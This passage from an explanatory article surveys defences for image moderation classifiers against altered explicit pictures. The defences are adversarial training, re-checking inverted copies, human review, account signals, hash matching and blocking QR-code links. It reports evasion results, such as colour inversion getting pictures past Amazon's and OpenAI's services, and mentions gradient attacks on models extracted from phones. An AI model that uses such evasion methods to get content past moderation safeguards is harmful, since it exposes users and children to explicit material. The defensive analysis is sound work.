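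Training a classifier on altered pictures may not protect it against other kinds of edits, since networks trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks much the same. The training can also increase false alarms. If it includes explicit pictures too damaged for a person to recognise, the classifier may learn to flag blurred or noisy pictures in general.

A vendor could instead train a separate program to detect altered pictures before they reach the classifier. Li and colleagues warn that this would raise false alarms, because many ordinary uploads resemble altered ones. A grainy photograph taken at night can look like one with added noise. The researchers also cite earlier work in which attackers got past such programs. Another proposal is to combine several classifiers and add randomness to the decision, so an attacker can't tune a picture to one fixed model. The team could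 not test any of these defences because the vendors controlled the models.

### Checking several versions or regions

A platform can also undo likely edits and classify the picture again. This should work especially well against inversion, which got 423 flagged pictures past Amazon's service in the 2026 test. A platform could submit each upload along with an inverted copy. If the upload had already been inverted, the copy would match the original picture, apart from any changes due to file compression, and the service should flag it. The check would double the number of queries, and an uploader could still get around it by combining inversion with another edit.

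Classifying more versions of each picture costs more and can add false alarms. At the $1 per 1,000 queries that AWS charged around 2019, classifying 100,000 uploads would cost $100, and classifying four versions of each would cost $400. Suppose 99,000 of those uploads are harmless and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 990. If the platform blocks a picture when any of its four versions is flagged, false alarms could rise to about 3,900, though they would rise less if the same pictures caused errors in every version.

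A single file can display more than one image. Yuan and colleagues found an advert that showed different content on a white background than on a black one. Animated pictures were also common among the adverts. Malèna compared each frame of these with the next, kept only the first if they were similar, and checked all of them if they differed greatly.

Malèna's check of each person in a picture took 2.3 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, one card would take about 64 hours to check 100,000 uploads, so a platform receiving that many a day would need at least three. Yuan and colleagues considered this too slow for immediate decisions but thought more hardware would solve the problem.

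The researchers still recommended that platforms add a detector like Malèna, although they acknowledged that an attacker who knew its design could evade it. For example, if an altered picture fooled the part of Malèna that finds people, the detector would have no region to examine.

### Sending uncertain pictures to people

A human reviewer can recognise a naked person in a green or grainy picture, but the platform first has to select that picture for review. An example rule in AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* selects pictures with more than 95% confidence for swimwear or underwear and less than 98% for "suggestive". Such rules select an edited picture only if the classifier still gives it a relevant label, so an edit that leaves the classifier confident that the picture is harmless also keeps it out of the review queue.

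If 100,000 uploads include 100 explicit pictures that the classifier missed, a random 5% sample would contain 5,000 pictures but only about five of the missed ones. Reviewing the sample would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per picture. Random review is therefore useful for estimating how often the classifier fails, but it is a poor way to catch individual explicit pictures.

Human review also delays publication if the platform holds pictures until someone has checked them. If the platform publishes them first, people may see an explicit picture before a reviewer does. The work exposes reviewers to disturbing material, and they may disagree about borderline pictures.

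AWS closed its review service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Existing customers can continue to use it, but AWS plans no new features. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and one source of reviewers for the service, closed to new customers on the same day, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original artificial artificial intelligence*. A platform that starts using Rekognition after that date has to build its own review queue or find another supplier.

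A platform can also recheck old pictures after a model update, which might catch edits that fooled the previous model. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, its tool for analysing images in bulk closed to new customers on 30 April 2026. They can still send stored pictures through the ordinary image service.

Alecci and colleagues point out that these defences cost far more than the edits they are meant to stop. An uploader can alter thousands of pictures automatically with free software, but the platform has to pay for extra checks on every upload, including harmless ones.

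### Accounts, copies and contact details

Platforms can use information that an image classifier isn't given, such as who posted a picture and what else that account has done. Suppose someone uploads 30 pornographic pictures with inverted colours to a site that uses OpenAI's service. At the 8.1% success rate in the 2026 test, about two would get through, but the other 28 would leave a record of violations. The platform could then suspend the account and review everything it had posted. OpenAI's developer guide suggests that developers act against accounts that submit flagged content.

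Account bans varied widely between the two Chinese platforms. Yuan and colleagues identified 3,080 accounts on Baidu's Tieba that had posted the disguised adverts. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of them (89%). On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active. Yuan and colleagues do not report why Baidu removed the accounts or how long each one lasted, so these figures do not show how quickly either platform acted.

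Even prompt bans may have little effect on advertisers who use many accounts. The largest campaign ran for three months and used 1,314 accounts to publish 1,515 posts, so most accounts had already published their only advert by the time Baidu could have banned them for it.

Some of the accounts had been hijacked from ordinary users. The researchers identified 166 of these among the 332 accounts that remained on Tieba, and 211 on Weibo. Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of 1,676 hijacked accounts without explaining the difference. A permanent ban would punish the owner of a hijacked account, so a platform might do better to lock the account until the owner regains control.

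An account's behaviour can reveal that it is advertising, whatever its pictures look like. The hijacked Weibo accounts had posted nothing of their own for months or years, then began posting adverts in the comments on popular posts. Accounts created for advertising posted more than 30 times a day, sometimes in meaningless sentences. On Tieba, such accounts often had names made of rare characters and followed few forums. Harmless users can also behave in these ways, so these signs justify a review better than an automatic ban.

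Platforms can also look for copies of pictures they have already removed. Microsoft Research and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing PhotoDNA, a hash-matching system, in 2009. It originally converted a picture to black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading in each square. Its uses now include finding intimate images shared without consent.

Matching should be useful against advertisers because they reuse so much material. Yuan and colleagues compared distinctive details in the explicit regions of 4,353 adverts and found that 3,981 shared explicit content with at least one other. Checking every pair means about 9.5 million comparisons, which is practical for a study but not for every upload to a large platform. A platform could instead compare new pictures with a short list from known campaigns, although looser matching would produce more false matches.

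An advert's contact details may be an even better target. One QR code, which led to a download page for a pornographic app, appeared in 669 adverts, or 15% of the total. Blocking that link would have made all 669 useless, however well their pictures were disguised. Platforms would first need software to read the distorted codes. Six codes in the largest campaign used a link-shortening service run by Sina, the company behind Weibo, so Sina could have disabled those links even though the adverts were on Baidu's forums.

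### Detection on phones and legal duties

Some nudity detection now runs on phones. In December 2021, Apple added Communication Safety to its Messages app. The feature blurs pictures that appear to show nudity and warns children who receive or try to send them. Google announced similar warnings for its own Messages app in October 2024. Because both companies run the classifier on the device, it can check encrypted messages that a server cannot read. However, the server has no record of repeated violations to use against a sender, and anyone who extracts the model from a phone could run gradient attacks on it.

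Some legal duties depend more on reports and image matching than on classifiers. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A classifier can't establish whether such an image breaks the law, because the image alone doesn't show whether the person consented to its publication.

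The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 relies more heavily on detection. Social platforms that allow pornography and that children are likely to use must have highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Platforms that ban pornography for all users are exempt from the age-check requirement but must still protect children from it, so it matters more on those platforms if a classifier misses altered pictures.
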